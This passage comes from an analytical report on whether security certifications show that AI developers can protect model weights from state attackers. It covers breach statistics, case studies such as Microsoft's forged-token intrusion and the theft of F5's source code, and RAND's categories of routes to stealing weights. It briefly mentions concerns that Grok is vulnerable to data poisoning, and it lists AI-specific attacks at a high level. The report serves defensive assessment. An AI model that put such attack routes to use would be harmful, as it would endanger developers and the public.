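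The appeals court's decision means the government's security argument can't simply be dismissed as a pretext. But the same court had written in April that the "impetus" for the designation was a refusal by Anthropic, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Pentagon's stated worry was that Anthropic might tamper with its models, not that a foreign government might steal them. The cancellation therefore provides almost no evidence of how well Anthropic guards its weights.

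The treatment of xAI supports the same conclusion. The Pentagon reportedly agreed in February 2026 to use xAI's model, Grok, in classified systems. In a letter to Hegseth the next month, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the National Security Agency, in a classified review, had found "particular security concerns" with Grok that other models didn't have. People who had reviewed Grok for the government also told the newspaper that it was more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model relies on.

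Warren is a critic of the administration, and her letter relies on press reports. The concerns were also about how Grok behaves, not how xAI stores its weights. But if the reports are right, the Pentagon cleared the way for a model its own security agency had doubts about, and in the same week moved to expel a company that had passed 18 months of vetting. In deciding which developers to keep, the department seems to have cared more about whether they accepted its terms of use than about security.

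## Statistical studies of whether certified organizations are breached less

If security credentials are good evidence of working controls, companies that hold them should suffer fewer breaches than similar companies that don't. Nobody seems to have tested this properly for SOC 2 or ISO 27001, which OpenAI and Anthropic both hold. The best figures come from a British scheme for basic security and cover small organizations.

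### SOC 2 and ISO 27001

No well-known study compares the breach rates of companies with and without a SOC 2 report. *Cyber risk and voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) audits* (Schoenfeld, 2024) uses hand-collected data on public companies and is one of the first systematic studies of the costs and benefits of these audits. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Schoenfeld points out that surveys of auditing research deal almost entirely with financial audits. Confidentiality probably adds to the lack of research, since researchers can't compare the two groups without knowing which companies have a report.

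Accounting research provides some evidence that outside scrutiny helps prevent data breaches. It has found that a company becomes less likely to suffer a breach when its financial audit improves for reasons that have little to do with the company itself. The auditors apparently tell managers more about the company's data systems and give them more reason to keep internal controls working.

*The stock market impact of information security* (2019) examines how share prices reacted to 76 ISO 27001 certifications and 145 awards under the British Cyber Essentials scheme. Share prices tended to do better than expected after a Cyber Essentials award and worse after an ISO 27001 certification. Investors may have worried about the cost of ISO 27001 or wondered why the company needed it. Neither reaction shows whether the companies had fewer breaches afterwards.

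PECB, a certification body with an obvious interest in the matter, makes a blunter claim in *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014 2015*. The claim would be weak evidence even from a neutral source. If 5% of large companies held a certificate that gave no protection, there would still be about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of the 20 largest breaches involved a certified company.

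### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

The British government created Cyber Essentials to protect organizations of any size against common attacks from the internet. Applicants must have specific controls in five areas: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access control and protection against malware. They have much less choice of controls than they would under SOC 2 or ISO 27001. For the standard certificate, an organization assesses itself and an outside body verifies its answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, independent testers also check a sample of its systems.

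Organizations with Cyber Essentials certification made 80% fewer insurance claims in 2022 than organizations that had the same policy but no certificate, according to the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The figure comes from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defense agency. The NCSC later put the difference at 92%, using data from the company that provides free insurance with the certificate.

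According to IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance*, that insurance is only for organizations with an annual turnover under £20 million and pays out at most £25,000. A frontier developer is very different from a typical policyholder. DSIT also repeats the 80% figure without giving the number of claims behind it, so readers can't tell whether the rise to 92% is more than chance variation.

Part of the difference may come from the kind of organization that gets certified. About 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organizations held a certificate in early 2024, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. DSIT's consultants surveyed 606 current and former holders and 516 organizations that had never had a certificate. Holders rated their concern about a cyberattack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for the others. Holders also thought it highly likely that they would have put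 the controls in place anyway.

But only 16% of holders gave improving their security as their main reason for first getting a certificate, while 35% said that a contract required it. So security-minded organizations choosing to certify probably don't fully explain the lower claims, although organizations that win such contracts may be better run than most. A better test would follow a group of companies before and after a customer required them all to get certified.

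There is also some technical evidence that the controls themselves work. DSIT cites a 2015 evaluation by Such and colleagues, in which the controls dealt with 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. Without the controls, all of them remained exploitable. This result does not cover attackers who bribe an employee, because they would not need such a vulnerability.

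DSIT's survey also included 53 organizations that had an ISO 27001 certificate but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% of them said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, and large AI developers may do much better, but the result is consistent with the fact that ISO 27001 lets companies accept risks.

### Which controls predict claims

Insurance brokers can study individual controls, because they ask clients about their security and later see who makes a claim. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) compared the firm's claims records with clients' answers to a self-assessment of several hundred questions. The best control was automated hardening, or using software to apply secure settings to servers and other systems. Companies that did this were nearly six times less likely to have an incident, according to Insurance Business'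 *Key controls linked to decreased risk of cyber incidents*.

Two years later, Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) highlighted companies that practice for a breach. Those with strong response plans were 13% less likely to have a serious incident, according to TechIntelPro's *Marsh McLennan* (2025). Planning was the fourth most effective control, after software that looks for signs of attack on individual machines, logging and monitoring, and training staff to recognize phishing.

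These two results are hard to reconcile, because a control that cuts incidents almost sixfold should rank far ahead of one that cuts them by 13%, yet hardening was not in the top three in 2025. Marsh may have changed its method or its definition of an incident. The general finding that companies with more controls make fewer claims is more believable than either ranking.

| Evidence | Who was compared | Result | Who produced the figures |
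|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Essentials, 2022 claims (DSIT) | Holders of the same insurance policy, with and without a certificate | 80% fewer claims | The NCSC, part of the government that backs the scheme |
| Cyber Essentials, later claims (NCSC) | Organizations with and without a certificate | 92% less likely to claim | The provider of the scheme's free insurance |
| Automated hardening, 2023 (Marsh McLennan) | Clients that did and didn't use it | Nearly six times less likely to have an incident | Marsh, which sells insurance and advice on risk |
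| Response planning, 2025 (Marsh McLennan) | Clients with and without strong plans | 13% less likely to have a serious incident | Marsh |

Companies often buy better security after a breach, which can make good controls look useless in figures like these. Economists have tried to correct for this using a survey of Israeli firms that included questions about a cybersecurity directive. If the directive pushed some firms to add controls for reasons unrelated to their own past breaches, a comparison based on it can separate the effect of controls on breaches from the effect of breaches on controls. They found that firms with more controls became less likely to suffer a breach. The method works only if the directive affected breaches solely through the controls.

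A credential is evidence of safety only if holding it means that a company has controls like these. FedRAMP's baselines require secure settings and logging. A company with a SOC 2 report probably has them too, but a customer would have to check the report.

### When a seal attracts the wrong companies

A certificate can even be a bad sign. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) studied the seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which charged sites up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on the sites' own descriptions of their practices.

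Edelman examined about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the messages it received. It also installed the programs each site offered and scanned for spyware. Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one.

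Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to have the seal, so the seal's likelihood ratio for trustworthiness was about 0.45. A visitor who saw the seal should have trusted the site slightly less. The result held when Edelman controlled for a site's traffic and type, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

Economists call this adverse selection. A seal is worth most to a site that visitors would otherwise distrust, so a famous and honest shop gains little from one. Dishonest sites fail or don't apply if the certifier checks carefully, but if it hardly checks, they apply in larger numbers because they get more than honest sites do for the same fee. The certifier has little reason to stop them, because it loses a fee whenever it turns a site away. TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it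 had received since January 2003 led it to require any change from a site.

Visitors might be expected to catch on and ignore the seal, but that takes time. TRUSTe began with reputable members, whose good name made the seal valuable to later and worse ones. None of its 28 certified sites from January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's tests, while 3.4% of the 1,554 from January 2006 did. (Edelman had to assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.)

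TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn a seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. It could also have objected that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe's rules didn't forbid, such as sending hundreds of emails a week. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argued that visitors took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general. That is a fair reason to use the tests, but some of the sites that failed may have kept every promise they made to TRUSTe.

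A stricter seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants in more detail and seems to have done better. Only 3 of its 287 sites failed, compared with about seven expected in an average group of that size, a difference that could be luck. But among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the estimate for BBBOnLine was negative, though not statistically significant.

SOC 2 shares some of TRUSTe's weaknesses, since companies pay their own auditors and some customers never read the reports. An unknown startup also has more to gain from a report than an established company does. However, a careless company would need months of extra work to pass an honest Type 2 examination, and a careful company already does most of that work. Large customers often insist on a report, which pushes both careful and careless companies to get one.

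Selection in SOC 2 is therefore more likely to happen when companies choose an auditor, because only careless companies need a lenient one to pass. If the allegations against Delve are true, its network would have suited companies with something to hide, and many others that only wanted a low price.

Adverse selection is a minor concern for frontier developers. Business customers expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have SOC 2 reports regardless of their security, so seeking one does not suggest that either company's security is poor.

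### How breach counts can mislead

Even with good data on SOC 2 or ISO 27001, a simple count of recorded breaches could make certified companies look worse than they are, partly because they may notice more of the attacks against them. In DSIT's survey, 64% of holders agreed that certification made them better at identifying a common attack. Suppose 10% of uncertified companies suffer a breach each year and notice 30% of those breaches, while 6% of certified companies suffer one and notice 60%. The records would show breaches at 3% of uncertified companies and 3.6% of certified ones, even though the certified companies were breached less often.

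Large companies also attract more attacks and are more likely to hold certificates, so a comparison that ignores size can make certification look harmful even when it helps. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 large companies and 400 of 9,000 small ones are certified. Suppose also that an uncertified company has a 10% yearly risk of a breach if it is large and 1% if it is small, and that certification halves both risks. Certified companies would then suffer 42 breaches among 1,200, or 3.5%, and uncertified ones 106 among 8,800, or 1.2%. The rate would be almost three times as high among certified companies.

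The Cyber Essentials figures mostly avoid the problem of size, because the free insurance excludes large organizations. A study of SOC 2 would need to compare companies that are similar in size, industry and the value of their data.

### Why the figures don't cover espionage

We can't learn much about state attackers from any of these studies. Few of the organizations in them are worth a major intelligence operation, and the victims of a successful one may never find out. Experts told RAND that most well-resourced state attacks stay out of public view, so breach statistics would miss them. Insurance data is especially unhelpful because organizations make claims only for losses they notice, and a spy who just copies a file demands no ransom and causes no outage.

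Insurance claims can reveal little about whether certification stops state attackers. Suppose an insurer covers 5,000 certified companies and 5,000 uncertified ones. Criminals breach 100 of the certified companies and 500 of the others. State attackers breach five in each group, and one victim in each group notices. The insurer records 101 breaches among certified companies and 501 among the rest, which is 79.8% fewer. If certification had stopped every state attack, the insurer would have recorded 80.0% fewer. The two percentages are too close to show whether certification stops all state attacks or none. A larger sample would not help, because the breaches nobody noticed would still be missing.

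### Baseline controls against AI-assisted attacks

Baseline controls are still worth having, and AI has made neglecting them more dangerous. On November 24, 2026, the UK's NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that nearly everything it had seen "can be prevented by implementing cyber security best practice".

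The attackers had paired software meant for authorized security testing with cheap AI models. They exploited familiar weaknesses, but searched faster and more thoroughly than people could without such tools. NCSC's blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) warned that an attacker can now find a forgotten key in minutes when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. That makes the continuous checks in FedRAMP 20x look more useful than before.

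The NCSC's statement is a judgment about the attacks it knew of, not a comparison of organizations with and without good practice. These tools are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, but the agency warned that later versions might be stealthier. Martin says the FBI has found both state-sponsored groups and criminals using one of the tools, Artex. Good practice may therefore stop some state attacks, at least when the state uses the same tools as other attackers.

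A week later the NCSC told organizations to reassess their risk. Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a practice network with no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC's post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), called for action from all organizations, not only likely targets of spying.

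Its advice to connect fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours was still fairly basic. By comparison, one of the success stories in DSIT's evaluation of Cyber Essentials is a family court service that installs fixes within 14 days.

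## Case reports of state attackers breaching certified companies

Breach statistics can't show whether certified companies resist spies, but one well-documented breach is enough to show that a credential doesn't guarantee that they do. The details of a breach can also show why the credential didn't help. If the attacker used a system that the assessors never examined, a wider assessment scope would help. If a control that they did examine failed, deeper testing would help. If the attack used a weakness that the standard doesn't require companies to fix, only a tougher standard would help.

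The best-documented case is the theft of American officials' email from Microsoft's cloud in 2023.

### The stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of US officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents, and Microsoft cooperated fully. The victims of the group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, shortly before the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing.

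The hackers could get in without a password by forging tokens, the small pieces of data that a cloud service's login system issues when a user logs in. The mail server checks only that a token has a valid digital signature, made with a secret signing key. Anyone who has the key can forge a token for any user, so even the strongest login method doesn't protect the account.

Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts and had planned to retire in March 2021. Microsoft had been replacing its consumer keys by hand, but it stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after the manual process contributed to a major outage. It had no system to warn staff that an old key still worked.

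A consumer key also should not have worked on government mailboxes. But Microsoft had begun to list its consumer and business keys in one place without properly updating the software that distinguished between them. Exchange Online, its mail service for organizations, therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. With the old key and this flaw, the hackers could access essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

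When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. It had investigated 46 hypotheses, including that a dishonest insider was involved or that the group had used a quantum computer. In September 2023, it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a snapshot of a computer's memory saved after a failure. Microsoft soon realized that it had no evidence that any crash dump contained the key. It didn't correct the announcement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

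Microsoft suspects a connection to an earlier intrusion by the same group. The hackers had compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft then gave the engineer access to its corporate network without noticing that the device was compromised, and the hackers were inside that network between April and August 2021. Microsoft has found no direct evidence that they took the key then.

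A thief can copy a signing key or a set of model weights without removing the original. Microsoft learned of the theft only because the hackers used the key on Microsoft's own servers. Someone who stole model weights could run them on private computers, so the developer might never get a similar warning.

### How the State Department noticed

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. On June 15, 2023, the department's security team noticed something odd in its mail system, and the next day a custom alarm called "Big Yellow Taxi" went off several times.

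The alarm relied on a log that records when someone opens messages in a mailbox and which application they use. Microsoft provided this log only to customers who paid for a premium license, as the department had. The department's analysts had spent three years learning what normal access looked like. The alarm had produced false positives before, and this activity could also have been legitimate, but the analysts investigated and called Microsoft.

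Microsoft first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or compromised devices. It took ten days to discover that they were forging tokens.

Other victims could see much less. The Commerce Department, which heard about the intrusion from Microsoft on June 23, didn't have the premium license, and Microsoft hadn't collected the detailed records for customers without one. Microsoft first gave June 21 as the date the hackers had accessed Commerce's data, but logs it provided later showed access from June 6.

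If the State Department had relied on the standard service, the theft might have continued for much longer. The Board recommended that FedRAMP strengthen its logging rules and require providers to give customers such logs for free.

### The Board's verdict on Microsoft

The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and in need of an overhaul, and found that management had given too little priority to security investment and risk management.

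The comparison with Microsoft's competitors is the most convincing part of the argument. In 2009, hackers whom Google has linked to Storm-0558 broke into Google and dozens of other companies. Google responded by rebuilding its login system. Where possible, it now replaces keys automatically and records every token it issues, so a forged token stands out because it has no record. Amazon's system signs each request with a signature that can authorize only one specific action.

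At least one major cloud company already used each of the safeguards the Board recommended. The Board judged that any of them would have helped prevent, limit or detect the theft. So a commercial company could have defended itself against this state operation, at least when the hackers used the key.

Microsoft's compliance pages have for years listed a FedRAMP authorization, SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates for services including Exchange Online, though the Board's report doesn't list these credentials. The full scope of the assessments isn't public, so it is unclear whether any assessor examined the consumer login system that held the key.

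Microsoft could have had a good reason to leave that system out. FedRAMP's current rule covers systems likely to affect federal data, and nobody expected a consumer key to open a government mailbox. Because a provider draws the boundary based on the connections it knows about, it can leave out systems that hackers find a way to use.

The software that accepted the forged tokens was part of the mail service, so it was almost certainly in scope. The usual audit tests, such as checking whether staff review access rights, would probably have missed the flaw. To find it, someone would have had to sign a token with the wrong key and see whether the mail server accepted it.

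The Board also found that the government's compliance rules "do not consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance". Microsoft could therefore have met every requirement and still lacked the safeguards that its competitors used.

The Board asked NIST to update its catalog of controls and asked FedRAMP to re-examine old authorizations, especially for services that had become widely used. Nine months later, FedRAMP authorized Microsoft's GCC High even though its own reviewers lacked confidence in the product.

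### The test account at Microsoft

In January 2024, while the Board was still working, Microsoft disclosed another intrusion, this time by a group it calls Midnight Blizzard. The US government has attributed the group to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

The hackers got in by password spraying, which means trying a few likely passwords on many accounts. Microsoft (2024) says this worked on an old test account without multi-factor login. An old test application still had high-level permissions in Microsoft's corporate network, and the hackers used it to get from the test environment into corporate email. They reached highly sensitive mailboxes and later some of the company's source code and internal systems.

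State attackers don't have to use their best methods if a simple one works. An amateur could have carried out the first step of this attack, password spraying. FedRAMP's Low baseline already requires multi-factor login, which would probably have stopped it.

Microsoft described the account as part of a "legacy, non-production test tenant", a separate environment that doesn't serve customers. That suggests it was outside the services that FedRAMP and the private auditors had examined, although the public documents don't confirm this. In an authorized service, an automated check of the kind that FedRAMP 20x now encourages could have found the missing login protection overnight, but it would have missed the test environment if nobody had put it on the list of systems to check.

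Corporate email can also fall outside an assessment, as the earlier FedRAMP draft suggested. The government's review could therefore reasonably have excluded the emails that Microsoft's employees exchanged with government customers about those customers' systems. The hackers stole some of this correspondence, and in April 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to take protective action in response.

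The Board didn't investigate this intrusion, but was troubled that it came only months after the first. It saw this as a further sign that Microsoft had not yet given security the necessary priority.

### F5's source code

The 2025 breach of F5 is probably the closest parallel to a theft of model weights, because the hackers took the company's own technology. F5 sells BIG-IP, a family of products that direct and filter network traffic for large organizations.

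On August 9, 2025, F5 learned that a state attacker had been inside its systems for a long time. According to F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, the attacker had access to the BIG-IP development environment and to an internal platform where engineers share knowledge. The attacker stole parts of the BIG-IP source code and information about security flaws that F5 had not yet announced. Some of the stolen files described how a small percentage of customers had set up their F5 products.

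F5 didn't name a country in the filing. In a letter to F5, Senator Cassidy quoted the US government's description of the attacker as "nation-state affiliated". The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the attack has been attributed to an espionage group based in China.

F5's certificates cover other parts of the business. Its *SOC 2 Type II* page lists Distributed Cloud, Bot Defense and Silverline as the products in scope and doesn't mention the BIG-IP development environment. F5 also has ISO 27001 certificates for its Distributed Cloud Services and its global support organization. The SOC 2 page is undated, so it doesn't prove that F5 held the same credentials in August 2025, though a company with an established audit program probably did.

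Almost all the known damage was outside the systems that had been audited. F5 found no evidence that the attacker had accessed its Distributed Cloud or Silverline systems. The audits may have made those systems harder to break into, or the attacker may not have been interested in them, since the source code and the list of unfixed flaws would be far more useful for spying on F5's customers. Nobody outside the investigation can tell which explanation is right.

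The customer information also shows how data can move out of an audited area. F5 found no evidence that the attacker had reached its system for managing support cases, but the stolen files contained internal notes about customers, of the kind engineers use to solve problems and fix bugs. The public descriptions don't make clear whether the ISO certificate for global support covered the platform where those notes were kept.

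In *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), F5's security chief admitted that the company's controls were "uneven—strong in some places and not in others". F5 has since improved how it tracks its equipment and installs security fixes, and added monitoring software to some of its own network devices. Tracking equipment and installing fixes are baseline controls, which suggests that some of the weaknesses were ordinary.

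F5 disclosed that its certificates were limited. It told investors in its annual report that outside experts "certify components of our cybersecurity program" (reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *F5, INC. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC*, 2025). A customer who overlooked the word "components" might still have assumed that the certificates applied to BIG-IP.

The public didn't hear about the breach until October 15, 67 days after F5 learned of it, because the Justice Department had decided that a delay was justified. A customer who looked up F5's certificates during that time would have had no reason to suspect a problem. A credential records past assessments, and the company that holds it may know about a serious breach that its customers don't know about.

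### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI said North Korea "was responsible for the theft", according to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. North Korea denies it.

In its *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, Binance said that a single engineer's compromised laptop might have let the attacker submit unauthorized withdrawals. At that point, the company had found no evidence that anyone had stolen the private keys to its wallets.

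The hackers had destroyed their tools and traces as they went, which made the investigation harder (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). By November 3, Binance had traced the campaign back to June and found that the hackers had compromised several employees' devices. They had used fake job interviews, malicious software and one of Binance's internal AI tools (Greig, 2026, *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*).

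The attack began when an engineer tried to install a popular AI coding tool and downloaded malicious software instead. Binance's security team detected the software and replaced the device, but the hackers had already learned a lot about the engineer and other members of the development team, and they continued the attack for four more months. An auditor who later reviewed only the malware incident might well have concluded that the control had worked.

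Auditors usually test whether staff respond correctly to an incident. It is much harder to test whether staff would recognize that several small incidents belong to one operation. A patient state attacker can lose one foothold after another and still make progress, as long as each provides information that helps with the next.

It is unclear which certificates Binance held in October 2026, or whether any of them covered the systems involved. The theft is therefore good evidence of how a state-backed group operates, but not that a particular certificate failed. After the theft, Binance hired three security firms, including Google's Mandiant, to review its security (Bulusu, 2026, *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach*).

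### Incidents at AI developers and their suppliers

The best-known intrusion at a frontier developer happened at OpenAI in early 2023. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had taken details from an internal forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

OpenAI told its employees and board of directors about the breach of its staff forum, but not the public or the FBI. Its executives believed that the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government, so this was not a known state attack. It is unclear which audits OpenAI had completed at the time. They probably wouldn't have covered a staff forum anyway, since such audits usually concern products for customers. But employees had evidently written some design know-how in the forum, and that is valuable to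 a rival developer.

Model weights have leaked too, though the best-known cases involved copies that developers had given to other people. In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024, a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. An audit of the developers' own servers wouldn't have prevented these leaks.

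In November 2025, an attacker stole data from Mixpanel, a company that OpenAI used to analyze visits to its API website. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations of some API users, but no passwords, API keys or conversations with models. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel. Nobody has publicly attributed the theft to a state.

OpenAI requires an annual independent audit of its suppliers' controls, so Mixpanel probably had some kind of security credential. Customers might have learned little about Mixpanel from OpenAI's SOC 2 report, since such reports can exclude subcontractors. The stolen contact details did not directly endanger model weights, but a spy could use them to write convincing messages to OpenAI's customers.

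The attack on the data supplier Mercor, which began with malware in LiteLLM's code, was more serious because it exposed information about AI training. Here too, reports mention hackers but no government.

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had uploaded confidential documents about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account while secretly working with companies in China. The espionage charges required proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that a government had directed it, so this isn't an established state operation either.

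Google's cloud business had SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certificates and a FedRAMP authorization while Ding was copying the files. It is unclear whether any of them covered the internal systems that held the files. Even if they did, Ding already had access to confidential files as part of the job. An access review checks whether an employee needs access, and Ding may have needed it.

### Why the credentials did not help

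The table sorts the incidents by most likely cause, as far as public records allow. It leaves out the leaks of LLaMA and the Mistral model because the developers had deliberately shared those copies.

| Incident | Who was responsible | Credentials and scope | Why they didn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, officials' email (2023) | A group linked to the Chinese government | Mail service covered; unclear for the system that held the key | The key system may have been out of scope, a check in the mail service failed, and the standards asked too little about keys |
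| Microsoft, corporate email (disclosed 2024) | Russia's SVR, according to the US government | Cloud services covered; the test account apparently not | Out of scope |
| F5 (2025) | An unnamed state, according to F5 | Cloud services and support covered; BIG-IP development not listed | Out of scope |
| Binance (2026) | North Korea, according to the FBI | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI's forum (2023) | A private individual, according to OpenAI's executives | Unclear | Probably out of scope |
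| Mixpanel (2025) | No public attribution to a state | Supplier's credentials unclear | Unclear; a customer's audit may leave out suppliers |
| Mercor (2026) | Hackers; no state named in reports | LiteLLM had used Delve for its certifications; Mercor's own are unclear | Malware arrived in outside software, which even a company with good policies can miss |
| Google (verdict in 2026) | An employee | Cloud services covered; unclear for the stolen documents | Probably beyond the standards, because the employee had legitimate access |

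In both state attacks where scope is the likely explanation, the hackers targeted the company's own assets: Microsoft's corporate email and F5's source code. This is a concern for model weights, which also belong to the company and are often kept on systems that no customer uses. A developer could reduce the problem by asking its auditors to examine its training clusters and research systems, and by publicly disclosing that they did.

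In the case of the stolen signing key, even an assessor who examined every one of Microsoft's systems might have approved them, because the rules didn't require the protections that would have stopped the attack. Better rules could have fixed this, since other companies already had those protections.

The cause of each breach is less certain than the table may suggest. Companies rarely publish the full list of systems an audit covered, and a victim's first explanation can be wrong, as it was at Microsoft and Binance. A company also has some reason to describe a breached system as old, isolated or unimportant.

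### What a handful of breaches can prove

Microsoft's mail service had several respected credentials, and state-linked hackers still read government email on it. Such credentials are therefore not sufficient to stop a state. The case doesn't show how often certified companies are breached, or whether they are breached less often than companies without credentials. Case reports like this one leave out failed attacks and thefts that nobody discovered.

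The same problem affects the known causes of breaches. Hackers may be easier to catch in audited systems because companies keep better logs there, and reporting rules may be stricter for those systems. If so, unaudited systems account for a larger share of breaches than the known cases suggest. Two of the four state attacks began outside the audited scope, but this doesn't show that half of all such breaches do.

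In a rare disclosure of failed attacks, Binance said it had stopped 57 separate attempts by North Korean hackers during 2026, according to Greig. The count is Binance's own and excludes any attempts it missed, but it suggests that a successful theft can happen at a company that blocks most attacks.

Suppose a company has a 98% chance of stopping each attempted breach, and the attempts are independent. Over 58 attempts, it would have about a 69% chance of failing at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁸). A single breach is therefore weak evidence that a company's everyday security is poor, though it is strong evidence that the company couldn't withstand a state that kept trying.

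One failure could also be harder for an AI developer to repair. Binance and its partners froze about $3 billion of the stolen cryptocurrency, but there is no comparable way to freeze a stolen copy of model weights.

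## Comparing the standards with the methods of state attackers

Following a standard perfectly protects a company only against the attacks that the standard covers. In the case of the stolen signing key, Microsoft could have met every government rule and still lacked the safeguards its competitors used. The protection of model weights may have similar gaps, even if an assessor examines every system that holds them and every control works.

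### Which attackers NIST planned for

NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B, 2020) contains the Low, Moderate and High baselines on which FedRAMP builds its own. It also lists the assumptions behind them, including that systems have many users, run on networks, and belong to organizations with the resources to put the controls in place.

A second list gives conditions that the baselines do not address. One is that "advanced persistent threats" exist within the organization. These are skilled, well-funded attackers, typically states, who can stay hidden in a network for months or years. Another is that insider threats exist, meaning employees or contractors who might misuse their access. If either is present, NIST advises that the organization will likely need additional controls from the full catalog, SP 800-53.

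This warning applies to all three baselines, including High. A more sensitive system gets a baseline with more controls because a breach would do more harm, not because its attackers are assumed to be more dangerous.

The baselines do provide some protection against spies and insiders, such as the multi-factor login that Microsoft's old test account lacked. FedRAMP also adds some controls to NIST's lists. But NIST meant the baselines as a starting point for each organization to adjust to its own threats. An organization has to record its reasons for removing a control, but a failure to add one is much easier to overlook.

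Both conditions plausibly apply to frontier developers. A jury has convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage, and a state attacker had long-term access to systems at F5, another technology company. By NIST's reasoning, a developer that meets only the High baseline has probably not done enough.

NIST wrote a separate standard, SP 800-172, to address advanced persistent threats. The 2021 edition adds 35 requirements to SP 800-171, the list that many defense contractors must follow. Because an attacker may get past the outer defenses, the requirements are meant to limit the damage an intruder can do as well as to keep intruders out. One requirement is dual authorization, under which two people must approve a critical operation. Others require a security team on duty around the clock and regular searches for intruders that the alarms have missed.

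Most contractors never have to meet the 35 enhanced requirements in NIST SP 800-172. The Pentagon's CMMC Level 3 includes 24 of them, but not dual authorization. Like the other defense rules, the enhanced requirements would not normally cover a training cluster. Anthropic's public attestation is for SP 800-171, which is less demanding.

### Which routes to the weights audits reach

RAND's 38 routes to the weights are a useful test of the private and federal audits because RAND tried to leave out purely theoretical attacks. It included a route if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts reported cases that weren't public. The routes fall into nine categories. The last column of the table is a judgment based on the audit rules, not one of RAND's findings.

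| Category | Number of routes | Examples | What ordinary audits check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Attacks on software with known or undiscovered flaws | Whether staff install fixes, which don't exist for undiscovered flaws |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Phishing, guessed passwords | Most of the standard defenses |
| Undermining the login or encryption system | 4 | Forged credentials, secret backdoors | Whether the company uses accepted methods, but rarely whether they have hidden flaws |
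| Going around the main defenses | 3 | Wrong settings, a less secure copy of the data | Settings and access for the systems in scope |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Tampered machine learning software, imitating a model from its answers | Little beyond general software security |
| Reaching data or networks that are hard to access | 3 | Getting into an isolated network, picking up a machine's radio emissions | Very little |
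| Physical access | 7 | Planted devices, an armed break-in | Locks, guards and visitor logs |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampered equipment, malicious code in a shared library | Reviews of suppliers, mostly on paper |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, a spy who applies for a job | Background checks and training |

Audits are most useful against the methods that state attackers share with criminals, such as stealing passwords and exploiting old software. They check much less of the defense against attacks that depend on spies, special equipment or physical force. RAND's experts also disagreed more about how feasible those attacks are, so outsiders have the least information about them.

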